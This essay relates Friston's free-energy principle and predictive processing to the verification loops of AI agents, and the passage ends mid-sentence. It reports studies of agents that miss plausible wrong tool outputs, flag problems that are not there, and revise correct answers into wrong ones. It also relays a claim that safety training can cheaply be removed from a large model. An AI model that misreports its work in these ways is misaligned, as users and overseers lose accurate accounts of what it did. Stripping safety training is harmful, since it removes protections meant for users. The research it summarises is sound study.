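# Predictive processing as a design principle for AI agents: what verification loops share with Friston's free-energy theory and what they leave out

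## The brain theory and the agent loop

Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain predicts its sensory input and uses its prediction errors to revise its model of the world and guide action. Its most ambitious mathematical version is the free-energy principle of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. Friston holds that the same equations describe any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, whether or not it has a brain.

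Software engineers have meanwhile built something superficially similar. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files, run programs or search the web as well as write text. Many agents now work in a verification loop, in which the agent takes an action, observes the result, compares it with a standard and corrects whatever falls short. Some designers describe these loops in Friston's terms. Whether that description fits depends on the details of both the loops and Friston's theory, which is the more detailed of the two.

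### Perception as inference

In 1867 the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that people perceive objects by unconscious inference. The nerves register only effects, and the mind infers their cause, an object of a certain kind in a certain place.

Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, describe perception as an inverse problem, in which an organism has to infer causes from their sensory effects. This is hard because one effect can have many causes. A dark patch on the retina, for example, may come from a shadow, a hole or a stain. Predicting effects from causes is easier. An organism that knows roughly how its senses respond to things can guess at a cause, predict what its senses should register if the guess is right, and compare that with what they do register.

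Wiese and Metzinger give the example of a teacher who finds a rude note on his desk, written in blue fountain-pen ink. Three students own such pens, each with a different brand of ink. The teacher guesses that student A wrote the note, has A write out the same message, and compares the two. If the inks differ, he moves on to B. Wiese and Metzinger acknowledge that the analogy is limited. A mismatch rules out one student but gives no other information about who wrote the note, whereas a brain faces a potentially infinite number of causes and cannot test them one by one. The world also changes while the brain is guessing.

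Modern theories express the same idea in terms of probability, using s for the hidden states, which are features of the world an organism cannot observe directly, and o for an observation. A generative model is a joint probability distribution, p(o,s), which assigns a probability to every combination of a hidden state and an observation it might cause. It is the product of the prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state before any observation, and the likelihood, p(o|s), which gives the probability of the observation if that state holds. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) uses the orientation of a line segment as an example of a hidden state. The prior might favour horizontal and vertical lines, and the likelihood would cover the noise in the retina's cells and the flattening of a three-dimensional scene into two dimensions. The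 hypothesis is that the brain computes as if it had such a model, even if the model is not a separate component in the brain.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible cause given the effect. It multiplies the prior probability of each hidden state by the likelihood of the observation under that state, then rescales the products to add up to one. The results are the posterior, p(s|o).

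Suppose a walker at dusk sees a dark shape on the path. From experience, the walker assigns a prior probability of 0.8 to a plastic bag and 0.2 to a cat. The probability of moving in the next few seconds is 0.9 for a cat and 0.1 for a bag. The shape moves. Multiplying each prior by the probability of movement gives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the cat and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the bag. Dividing 0.18 by the sum, 0.26, gives a posterior probability of about 0.69 for the cat.

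In this literature, a belief is a probability distribution over hidden states, written q(s). It need not match the posterior, and it does not mean holding a sentence true. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability of an observation under the generative model, −ln p(o). For the moving shape, it is −ln 0.26, or about 1.35. An observation that is certain to occur has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal rises as observations become less probable. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, prefer "surprisal" to the more common "surprise" because readers kept confusing the quantity with the feeling.

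The sum of 0.26 took one addition. In a realistic scene, the same step requires a sum or an integral over every possible combination of hidden states, and the number of terms can grow exponentially. A brain that did Bayesian inference would therefore have to approximate it. One way to do so is to reduce prediction errors, which, as Wiese and Metzinger explain, are not part of the case for Bayesian inference itself.

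### Four nested claims

Writers use the names in this field loosely. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, lists "predictive coding" and "the Bayesian Brain hypothesis" as other names for predictive processing. Keeping the terms separate is useful because evidence for a modest claim about visual cortex is easily mistaken for evidence about all living things.

Predictive coding, the narrowest claim, is that in a layered network predictions pass down the hierarchy and prediction errors, the differences between what was predicted and what arrived, pass up. Engineers had long used the idea in signal processing before Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied it to the visual cortex in 1999. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* that every area of the neocortex that sends a feedforward connection to another area also receives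 a feedback connection from it. This is puzzling if perception only collects features from the bottom up. In predictive coding, the feedback connections carry the predictions. The errors quickly revise an area's estimate of what is out there and slowly change the strengths of the connections, which improves the model. Experimenters have found neurons in visual and auditory cortex whose activity encodes predictions or prediction errors.

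Predictive processing turns this scheme into a general account of perception, attention and action. Wiese and Metzinger list twelve features that authors associate with it, ending with the free-energy principle, and treat seven as core. It mostly adds precision and control to predictive coding. Precision is the inverse variance of a signal, and it sets how much weight the signal's error receives, so a glimpse in fog counts for less than a look in daylight. Many authors explain attention as the adjustment of these weights. Control means that an organism can act to make its input match its predictions, and so keep quantities such as blood sugar and blood oxygen within survivable ranges.

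In active inference, perception and action both serve inference under one generative model, because the brain can remove a mismatch between prediction and observation either by revising its belief or by changing the world until the observation fits. When a person is about to scratch her chin, her brain predicts the sensations of a moving arm. The arm is still at rest, so the prediction error is large. To move the arm rather than drop the prediction, the brain has to reduce the precision it assigns to signals that the arm is not moving. The prediction then lasts long enough for the muscles to make it true.

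The theory treats goals as expectations. An organism that needs a certain temperature has a model that predicts that temperature, and it acts to make the prediction come true. The theory uses a related quantity, expected free energy, to model how the organism chooses among courses of action whose results lie in the future. Helmholtz also anticipated part of this when he suggested that every voluntary movement is an experiment on the world.

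The free-energy principle is the broadest claim. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) start from the question "if things exist, what must they do?", whereas many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist. They define a thing by a statistical boundary, meaning that the inside is independent of the outside given the states of the boundary. A thing that lasts keeps returning to a limited set of characteristic states. From these premises they derive a description in which the inside of the thing appears to infer what is outside and act on it.

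They compare the free-energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which a physicist can use to calculate a ball's path once the particulars are known, but which is not a set of instructions for throwing the ball. As mathematics, they write, the free-energy principle is not falsifiable. A researcher who commits to a specific generative model for a specific creature does have a falsifiable theory. How much the principle explains without such a model is disputed.

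A scientist can stop at any point along this road. One may accept that the visual cortex sends errors upward and doubt that muscles move by fulfilling predictions. One may accept active inference as a good theory of animals and see no use in extending its mathematics to everything that persists. It is less obvious that support does not flow automatically in the other direction either. Gershman shows that predictive coding is no general consequence of the free-energy principle. To derive it, Friston and his collaborators needed several further assumptions:

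- a generative model with a hierarchy of levels;
- beliefs that treat the hidden states as independent of one another and give each a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution;
- a quadratic approximation to free energy around the most probable state;
- gradient descent, the method of repeated small downhill steps, as the way of minimizing it.

Changing one of these may produce a different process. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) likewise treats the free-energy principle as one possible motivation for predictive coding, compatible with many other schemes. Each of the four claims is broader than the one before, but none proves the claim before or after it.

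### Variational free energy

Friston's argument for free energy starts from survival. A fish that stays alive spends nearly all its time in water. Under a model of the environments in which fish can live, being out of water has a very high surprisal, and an organism that survives must keep its surprisal low on average. But it cannot calculate surprisal directly, because p(o) is the intractable sum described earlier, so it needs a substitute that it can calculate.

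Physicists had developed such a stand-in for other problems, and researchers in machine learning took it over. In the 1990s Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used a function of this kind to train neural networks that they named Helmholtz machines. Variational free energy is

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL(q(s) || p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

In the first form, E_q is an average over hidden states, weighted by their probability under the belief q. Inside the brackets, ln q(s) is the log probability of a state under the belief, and ln p(o,s) is the log joint probability of that state and the actual observation under the generative model. F is large when the belief puts a lot of probability on states that fit badly with the model and the observation. To evaluate this form, an organism needs only its belief, its model and the observation, not the posterior or p(o). The average may still run over a vast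 number of states, so practical schemes restrict the belief to a simple shape such as a Gaussian.

The second form follows from the definition of conditional probability. Since p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), its logarithm is ln p(s|o) + ln p(o). The term ln p(o) is the same for every hidden state, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The remaining average, of ln q(s) − ln p(s|o), is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The other term, −ln p(o), is the surprisal.

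So F is the surprisal plus a quantity that cannot be negative, which makes F an upper bound on surprisal. That quantity is the distance between the belief and the correct Bayesian posterior.

The walker's numbers show how the bound behaves:

| Belief after the shape moves | Divergence from the posterior | Surprisal | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat 0.20, bag 0.80 (the prior, unrevised) | 0.52 | 1.35 | 1.86 |
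| cat 0.50, bag 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| cat 0.69, bag 0.31 (the posterior) | 0 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The entries are rounded to two decimals. As the belief improves, F falls until it equals the surprisal. Changing the belief cannot bring F below 1.35, because the shape moved and the model assigned that a probability of only 0.26. To lower F further, the walker needs a different observation. A shape that stayed still would have had a probability of 0.74 and a surprisal of only 0.30. In Friston's scheme, perception tightens the bound, and action changes what there is to observe.

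If the belief can take any shape, minimizing F is exact Bayesian inference. Gershman concludes that, for an organism that only observes, the free-energy principle then makes the same predictions as the simpler hypothesis that the brain is Bayesian. "Free energy" and "prediction error" are interchangeable only under certain assumptions. Buckley and colleagues show that with Gaussian beliefs and the quadratic approximation, F becomes a sum of squared prediction errors, each multiplied by its precision, up to terms that depend only on the precisions. Without those assumptions, a system may reduce some error and still have no free energy in this sense, because F requires both a belief and a generative model.

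### Execute, observe, compare, correct

The verification loop has a much shorter definition, which *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) sets out in four stages. The study concerns an AI business analyst sold by Leni, the company Dastidar founded, but the description fits many other systems.

1. Execute: the model performs an action, such as editing a workbook or answering a question.
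2. Observe: the system reads the result through a different path from the one that produced it.
3. Compare: it checks the observation against the original intent.
4. Correct: if there is a discrepancy, it makes a targeted repair and observes again. If there is none, it commits to the result.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make an online shop accept discount codes in lower case. The agent rewrites the relevant function and runs the test suite, a collection of small programs that call the shop's code with known inputs and check the outputs. Forty tests pass, but one fails because the function now crashes when the discount code is empty, instead of leaving the price unchanged. The agent reads the error message, adds a line to handle an empty code and runs the tests again. They all pass, and the agent reports that the job is finished.

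The verifier is the part of the loop that does the comparing. Here it is the test suite, but it can also be a second model or a calculation engine. Leni's spreadsheet system uses both. The main model writes formulas into a workbook with a software library that does not compute them, so the resulting values are not available to it. The spreadsheet program LibreOffice recalculates the workbook, separate code reads the values back, and a small model trained for the purpose compares them with the task. If this model flags a discrepancy, the main model repairs the workbook. The cycle runs at most twice. Dastidar considers observation the stage that everything else depends on, because a process cannot detect some of the defects it creates.

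Dastidar traces the pattern to two 2023 papers on language models, *Self-Refine*, by Madaan and colleagues, and *Reflexion*, by Shinn and colleagues. In both, a model improves its output over several rounds of its own feedback. Reflexion also stores that feedback as text in a memory for later attempts. *CRITIC*, published by Gou and colleagues in 2024, added external tools to the critique. How much a loop improves the output depends a good deal on whether the feedback comes from the model alone or also draws on such tools.

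By 2026 the loop had become ordinary engineering. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) survey the software that surrounds a model and turns it into a working agent. They organize its control around a cycle of planning, execution and verification. In their account, a good plan names the files to change, the conditions that must continue to hold and the commands that will check them. Execution takes place in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. Verification relies on what they call deterministic sensors, such as compilers, type checkers and tests. They want verification, rather than the model's confidence, to determine when the agent stops. It may stop because the checks pass, because further attempts bring no improvement, or because a person has to take over. They find that the engineering guides of OpenAI, Anthropic and LangChain (which makes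 tools for building agents) all recommend explicit loops.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases of the coding agent's work, which blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* uses a "like" button as its example. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands the result back. Users can write down the checks they would otherwise make by hand so that the agent can carry them out too, and the document recommends making those checks as quantitative as possible. OpenAI's series of engineering posts on its own coding agent also begins with the loop, in Bolin's (2026) *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

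Dastidar does not mention Friston or predictive processing, and the four stages make sense without either. But the agent loop and the free-energy principle may both draw on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and feedback. Fu and colleagues describe the software around the model as a cybernetic governor, and Buckley and colleagues report that some scholars trace the free-energy principle to cybernetic ideas about self-regulation. A shared origin could explain why the two are similar in outline, even if their mechanisms are quite different.

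### What to look for in a loop

Friston's free-energy theory has several parts, and a system could have some of them without the others. Six of these parts can be checked separately, so it is better to start with them than with the broader question of whether the loop minimizes free energy.

- The error signal. In predictive processing an error is the difference between a forecast and an observation. Failed tests are errors of some kind too, and it matters whether anything made a forecast that they contradict.
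- Evidence. A brain corrects itself against input from the senses. The verifier in a loop may be an outside program, or it may be the same model reading its own work a second time.
- Belief updating. Under Bayes' rule a belief moves by an amount that depends on the prior and on the reliability of the evidence. To compare an agent with this, one has to find something in it that plays the part of q(s), and see how far it moves.
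- Layered message passing. Predictive coding needs a hierarchy in which predictions descend and errors ascend at every level, and in which the same errors also drive learning.
- The choice of action. Active inference rates a possible action partly by what it would reveal about the hidden states, so an agent built on it would sometimes act just to find something out.
- Self-maintenance. The free-energy principle starts from systems that keep themselves in existence, and what such a system prefers is bound up with staying that way. For an agent with a task from a user, one has to ask where the standard of success comes from, and what would happen to the agent if it failed.

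## The error signal: a failed forecast or a missed goal

When one of the online shop's tests failed, the code had done something other than what the test's author wanted. This difference between a goal and an observation is a goal error. It doesn't depend on a forecast, and the agent may have run the tests without expecting any particular result. Goal errors are easy to confuse with prediction errors because diagrams show both as an arrow leading back to the start.

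A system has a prediction error only if it makes a forecast before the result comes in. For a goal error it needs only a standard, which a stranger may have written years earlier. Either error can be zero while the other is not. Suppose an agent has to state, before it runs a test suite, whether the tests will pass:

| Case | Forecast | Result | Prediction error | Goal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
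| Expected success | pass | pass | zero | zero |
| Unexpected success | fail | pass | non-zero | zero |
| Expected failure | fail | fail | zero | non-zero |
| Unexpected failure | pass | fail | non-zero | non-zero |

The zeros assume that the agent predicts a pass or a failure with certainty. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the tests passing has a surprisal of 0.11 if they pass and 2.30 if they fail, so even an expected success produces a little surprisal.

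Many programmers write the test for a new feature before the feature exists and run it once, expecting it to fail. They learn nothing new from the failure, even though the goal error is as large as it can be. If the test passes, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't exercise the new feature, and a careful programmer would investigate. A loop that compares results only with the tests would record a success and move on, because it can't distinguish an unexpected success from an expected one.

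Agents have trouble noticing wrong results that look normal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) studied how agents respond to faulty tools. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong. Prompting agents to check each result made no difference to detection. Reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points, and changed their plans more often, by 10.4, with no net effect on recovery. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to whether a tool reports an error, not to the content it returns. A wrong value in the right format produces no error message, so to notice it an agent needs some idea of what the value should have been. A forecast is one way to provide that, although these results do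 not show that it would be enough.

### Thermostats, nails and crosswinds

Correction by goal error is much older than predictive processing. A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the boiler on when it reads 17, without forecasting what the room will do next. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that purposeful behaviour works the same way, with the remaining distance from a goal steering the next movement. Wiener named the wider field cybernetics five years later. The 1943 paper already treated forecasting as optional. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, whereas simpler creatures follow their target without extrapolating, and the paper classed both as purposeful.

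The psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram turned the idea into a general unit of behaviour in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960). They called it Test-Operate-Test-Exit, or TOTE, and their example was hammering a nail. A person tests whether the nail's head is flush with the wood, strikes it if it sticks up, tests again, and stops when it is flush. The units can nest, so the hammering contains smaller loops for lifting the hammer and bringing it down.

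Dastidar's four stages fit this unit closely. Observing and comparing make up the test, executing and correcting are the operation, and committing to the result is the exit. The order differs slightly, since a TOTE unit tests before it does anything. The operation differs more, because a nail that sticks up needs another blow of the same sort, whereas a failed test may require almost any change to a program, and the language model has to work out which. That makes the agent far more capable than a thermostat, but it does not make the failed test a failed forecast.

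William Powers took the argument further in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). In his perceptual control theory, organisms vary their behaviour to keep what they perceive close to reference values, and higher levels of control set the references for lower ones. A driver in a gusting crosswind keeps the car in its lane by turning the wheel whenever the view through the windscreen drifts from where it should be. The driver doesn't have to predict the gusts or even know there is a wind. So an agent can function without forecasts, and goal error may be all it needs for work that is easy to check and undo. The well-known drawback of this kind of feedback is that it corrects an error only after the error has appeared. The delay is a serious problem when the error is a sent email or a deleted database, though it matters little in a draft.

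The error signal in an ordinary verification loop is therefore closer to that of TOTE or a thermostat than to Friston's. Some loops fall between the two. The agent in *PreFlect* (2026) replans when its progress stalls, which is a goal error, and when events violate the conditions that made its plan feasible. A plan that assumes a web page will contain a certain table includes a kind of forecast, even if the agent never writes it down as one.

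### Goals written as predictions

Active inference treats goals as expectations, so acting to meet a goal reduces prediction error. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) describes it as standard practice in active inference to use priors over desired observations instead of reward functions. On this view, the thermostat's setting is a prediction of 20 degrees, which the boiler makes true, and the test suite is a prediction that the shop will charge the right price.

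One advantage of the translation is that an agent can choose actions using existing methods of inference. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) quotes a summary of this reversal, in which the agent assumes that it has reached its goal and infers which actions it most probably took, instead of asking what to do to reach the goal. The translation also puts preferences and expectations on a common scale, so an agent can weigh a mild preference against a strong one, or against the value of finding something out.

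When a goal is encoded as a prior preference, an agent can still distinguish a failed forecast from a missed goal, because it measures the same observation against two distributions. Suppose a user wants the tests to pass, and the agent encodes this as a prior preference that gives a pass a probability of 0.99. The agent has just made a hasty edit, so it forecasts a pass with a probability of only 0.3. If the tests fail, the surprisal is −ln 0.7, or 0.36, under the forecast and −ln 0.01, or 4.61, under the preference, so the failure is expected but unwanted. If the tests pass, the two figures are 1.20 and 0.01, so the success is unexpected but wanted. If a single distribution served as both forecast and preference, an agent that wanted a pass would have to expect one, and it could never knowingly run a test that was going to fail.

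Formal models of planning in active inference use two distributions. One forecasts the outcomes of each course of action, and the other encodes which outcomes the agent prefers. Expected free energy includes the divergence between them. The slogan "it minimizes prediction error" loses this distinction between forecast and preference. It fits the simplest bodily movements better, such as scratching one's chin, where a single prediction of a moving arm serves as both forecast and command.

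A failed forecast and a missed goal call for different repairs. After an expected failure, the agent should change the code and leave its beliefs alone. After an unexpected success, the code may be fine, but the agent should correct its beliefs about it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, meaning that a belief should change to match the world, while a desire should lead someone to change the world.

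In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan imagined a man who predicts that he will be holding a cup and has beside him a photograph of his own hand holding it. Looking at the photograph would remove the visual prediction error, but in the wrong way. Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems and AI alignment at Charles University in Prague, answered that a still picture would clash with the rest of the man's model of the world. He granted that better illusions work, as in experiments where people come to feel a rubber hand as their own. He said perceiving and acting differ at the edge of the body, where a muscle can contract to match a prediction but a light receptor in the eye cannot. He also inferred from the theory that if expectations and wishes share the same machinery, people should be prone to some wishful thinking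 by default. They are, but many other things could explain that. The inference is a warning for engineers, because an agent that confuses the result it wants with the result it expects will be slow to notice a failure.

### Agents that forecast before they act

Some recent agents do forecast the next observation. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that runs from computer use to robotics, distinguishes anticipating an action's effects from verifying its outcome. Of the 64 benchmarks it examines, 5 explicitly assess anticipation and 3 explicitly assess verification. An agent can forecast well and use its forecasts to choose actions, but if it never compares them with what happens, it receives no prediction error.

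*PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes an agent for smartphone apps that predicts the layout of the next screen for each action it is considering. Simple rules flag problems in the predicted layout, such as a pop-up covering the buttons, and the agent picks the most promising action. The predictor gets the type of screen element right 89.4% of the time. After acting, however, the agent checks only whether the screen changed and whether a language model judges the new state correct, without using the predicted layout. If almost nothing changed, it retries the action in another format. If the screen changed in the wrong way, it goes back and temporarily blocks that action.

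Forecasts of this sort can still improve choices. In *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation* (2026), an agent views a predicted video of where a move would take it and may revise the move. The preview raised the success rate from 78.31% to 81.48% when the agent had no memory, but by only 1.01 points when it already had a memory that it updated from the results of its moves. Most of that smaller gain came on routes longer than 20 metres. Feedback evidently provided much of the same benefit as the forecast.

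*WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compares the page that follows each action with a forecast. Explorer agents first go through a website and record what each action leads to. The main agent looks up the recorded outcome of each candidate action, chooses one, and replans if the page it then sees differs from the expected page by more than a threshold. It succeeded on 63.0% of 165 web tasks, against 47.9% for the agent it extends. Adding only a summarized map of outcomes gave 57.4%, and adding only a planner gave 50.9%. The full system combined the two and added look-ahead and replanning at the same time, so these results don't show how much of the final gain came from reacting to mismatches.

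Li (2026), in *PreAct*, removed the check against the forecast and measured the result. *PreAct* speeds up repeated tasks on phones, desktops and websites. When an agent first succeeds at a task, such as adding a contact, the system compiles the run into a small program. Each state in the program includes a prediction about the screen, for example that a field labelled "First name" is visible. The program acts only if the prediction holds, and otherwise returns control to the full agent. Replays run 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the task from scratch. Without the screen checks, the program solved about 0.67 fewer of 15 phone tasks across three matched runs (p = 0.125), which is weak evidence of a small effect. Li notes that these short tasks rarely produce a surprise halfway through.

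A different check in the same system made a larger difference. Before storing a new program, *PreAct* tests for goal error by running the program from a clean start and asking an independent evaluator whether the task is done. This check increased the number of tasks completed by between 1.75 and 2.6 on each of three platforms. Without it, the store filled up with faulty programs, such as one that tapped through the whole contact form and pressed Save but didn't create a contact. That program replayed to its last step without trouble, so the predictions about the screen didn't catch the failure. Li compares the design to predictive accounts of learning but calls the analogy loose, because a mismatch only switches control between a fast mode and a slow one and does not adjust any estimate by degrees.

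The best evidence that a forecast can add something to goal error comes from a cooperative cooking game. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that infers which job its teammate is doing, such as washing or chopping, and predicts the small movements that go with it. If the teammate does something improbable under a stable and confident estimate, the agent drops its current job and plans again. The agent can therefore replan before anything has failed. For example, if the teammate unexpectedly turns towards the sink when the agent is also heading there, no dish is late yet and there may be no goal error to detect, but the turn has already contradicted the forecast.

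Goel and colleagues then kept the agent's estimate of its teammate in the planner's prompt but stopped contradictions from interrupting the current job. With one group of teammates in an open kitchen, the average reward fell from 1,533 to 1,190. It fell in eight of nine combinations of kitchen and teammates, although the spread between runs was often larger than the drop. They also tested other triggers for replanning. In the same open kitchen, replanning every ten steps earned 1,490 with 43 replans per game, and letting a second language model decide when to replan earned 1,480 with 119, while the forecasting agent needed two replans. Elsewhere, with another group of teammates, replanning every ten steps earned 515 against the forecasting agent's 337. The most consistent benefit of forecasting was fewer replans. The agent guessed its teammate's job about as well as a rival system without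 the interruptions (79% against 78% in the open kitchens), but it was half as likely to carry on with an unsuitable job after guessing right.

In these systems a mismatch mostly changes the plan. In *EMPIRIC* (2026) it can also change the model that produced the forecast, which is closer to what predictive processing requires. The robot lists the outcomes it expects from each step and checks them afterwards. If it expects two glued blocks to rise together and they separate, it stops. It may then revise the plan, gather more information, update its belief about the physical parameters or rewrite part of the program that simulates the world.

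### Does the forecast do the work?

When an agent performs better after learning to forecast, its forecasts may not be the cause. Che, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, using a small language model in a text-based game of household chores. One version learned to predict the true next observation. Another got the same training, except that the "correct" answer was a real observation from another moment in the game. A third received rewards by coin flip. The table gives the share of forecasts that were right and the share of single attempts that succeeded, with and without a list of permitted actions in the prompt.

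| Training | Forecasts right | Success with list | Success without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

Training the model on wrong answers ruined its forecasts but preserved most of the gain. Without the list, training on wrong answers even worked better than training on correct ones. All the trained versions considered more alternatives and spent less time repeating themselves, which probably explains much of the improvement. The result covers only forecasting as a training exercise in one small model, so it doesn't settle whether a larger agent gains from checking its forecasts while it works, as the cooking agent did. But it does mean that a higher score after "world-model training" is poor evidence that prediction caused the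 improvement.

Ordinary agents may also forecast without being designed to. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that language models sometimes predict in their reasoning what a command will return. On a set of terminal tasks, these predictions were right 69.9% of the time before training on environment prediction and 78.3% after. Agents seem less likely to forecast when it takes a separate step. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), many did not call an optional simulator even when it would have improved their foresight, and larger or more capable models called it less often.

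A language model could also supply a forecast through the probability it assigns to any text, including the output a tool is about to return. A designer could treat a low probability for that output as a warning. The warning would need careful interpretation, because an unimportant random identifier would trigger it and a wrong price might not. The standard verification loop does not use this probability.

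### Kulveit's missing loop

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) had earlier made a broader case, in *Predictive Minds*, that language models belong in Friston's framework. They compare training on text to perception, with the text as the sensory input and training adjusting the model to reduce its prediction error. They argue that a deployed model also acts, because people publish what it writes and carry out the plans it proposes, and other software uses its output. In their view, the model lacks a tight loop from its actions back to its perceptions. When a person moves a hand, they see the result at once. In 2023, a new generation of models appeared about once a year, and what the previous generation had done in the world mostly did not feed into its training.

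Tool-using agents have closed part of this loop. A coding agent edits a file, runs it, reads the results within seconds and bases its next action on them. But Kulveit and colleagues had already classed learning from the prompt and live web search as a minimal version of the loop. The version they had in mind runs from a model's actions in deployment to the training of a later model. In the podcast, Kulveit compared the loop within a conversation to a short-term memory that the model never stores.

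Designers have since found partial substitutes. *PreAct* keeps its programs and *WebATLAS* keeps its map of outcomes, so later tasks can benefit from earlier ones without any change to the model's weights. Developers also train models on the results of actions in simulated environments, as Che and colleagues did. This changes the weights, but *Predictive Minds* puts training environments in the minimal class too, because the actions do not come from deployment. By that paper's standard, the loop closes when a developer trains the next model on records of what the deployed one did, and it becomes tight only if this happens continuously. An agent that reads its test results but forgets them when the session ends closes the loop for acting but not for learning.

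Closing the loop would not settle which error the model learns from. *Predictive Minds* argues that a model in a closed loop would start changing the world to fit its predictions, which assumes that prediction error is still the training signal. A developer who rewards an agent for passing tests is training it on goal error. Kulveit answered in the podcast that such training fixes some of the model's beliefs, for instance about what a helpful assistant would write, and that these beliefs then work as goals. Filan doubted that training fixes them very deeply, since people can remove the safety training from a very large model for less than a hundred dollars.

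## Where the check comes from: self-critique and outside evidence

An error signal is only as reliable as the observation behind it. Light and sound reach a brain from outside, so they can contradict even its most confident predictions. A verification loop has no fixed counterpart to the senses. A model that only rereads its own work, as in *Self-Refine*, does not even meet Dastidar's requirement of a separate path for observing the result.

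### What a second reading can add

Suppose a user asks a model which of two rivers is longer. The model answers from memory and gets it wrong, and the user asks it to check. The model now has the question, its own answer and an instruction to look for mistakes. But the answer came from the question, the model's weights and the random draw that picks each word, and none of these has had any contact with the rivers since training ended. Let s be the truth about the rivers, x everything the model had to go on, and y its answer. For an ideal reasoner,

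p(s | x, y) = p(s | x)

so the answer adds nothing to what the reasoner already had. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. As *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains, processing can make data easier to work with but cannot add information to them.

Rereading can lower variational free energy (F) by improving the belief, but it doesn't change the surprisal. The walker can reduce F to 1.35 by thinking harder about the moving shape, but would need another look to reduce it further.

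Thinking harder can still help, because a real system rarely starts at the posterior. An encrypted message contains its secret, but it is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to what a limited observer can compute. Under that definition, computation can create usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

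Few people can factor 8,633 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can check whether 87 × 99 is right. That product is 8,613, and the correct factors are 89 and 97. A model that proposed the wrong pair could find its mistake by multiplying, with no outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, calls the difference between checking an answer and finding one the generation-verification gap, and treats it as the theoretical basis of self-refinement. Where the gap is wide, a second pass should help. For the two rivers, the model has no calculation to do and can only consult the same memory again.

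### Self-correction without outside evidence

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision that uses nothing from outside the model. They had a model answer a question, review its answer and answer again. After two rounds, scores on school maths problems fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's score fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

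Earlier papers had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% on the maths problems because it never revised an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues also found that a debate among copies of a model did worse than a majority vote over the same number of responses. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% and voting scored 88.2%. Voting averages out random errors but cannot remove an error that all the copies share, a limit that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*.

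Those models are long out of date, and the results from 2026 are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with public weights. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on yes-or-no questions about a passage, in 10 of 28 on school maths, and in 9 of 26 on problems about inferring causes from correlations. These counts reflect net changes in accuracy. On the yes-or-no questions, for example, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers and made 159 right ones wrong. Instructions that pushed the models harder to change their answers did more harm than good. The settings differ in their prompts and decoding, so the counts are a rough guide at best.

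Making the model stricter or more lenient doesn't solve this. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compared rules that sent an answer back for correction if any, most or all of several self-checks rejected it. Each rule traded off catching errors against preserving correct answers differently, but all of them broke more answers than they fixed.

The best evidence for intrinsic self-correction comes from tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses SAT problems. Each problem is a list of conditions like "A is true or B is false", and the solver has to choose true or false for every letter so that all the conditions hold. A solution can be very hard to find, but anyone can check it by going through the conditions one at a time. The table compares SAT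 with the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

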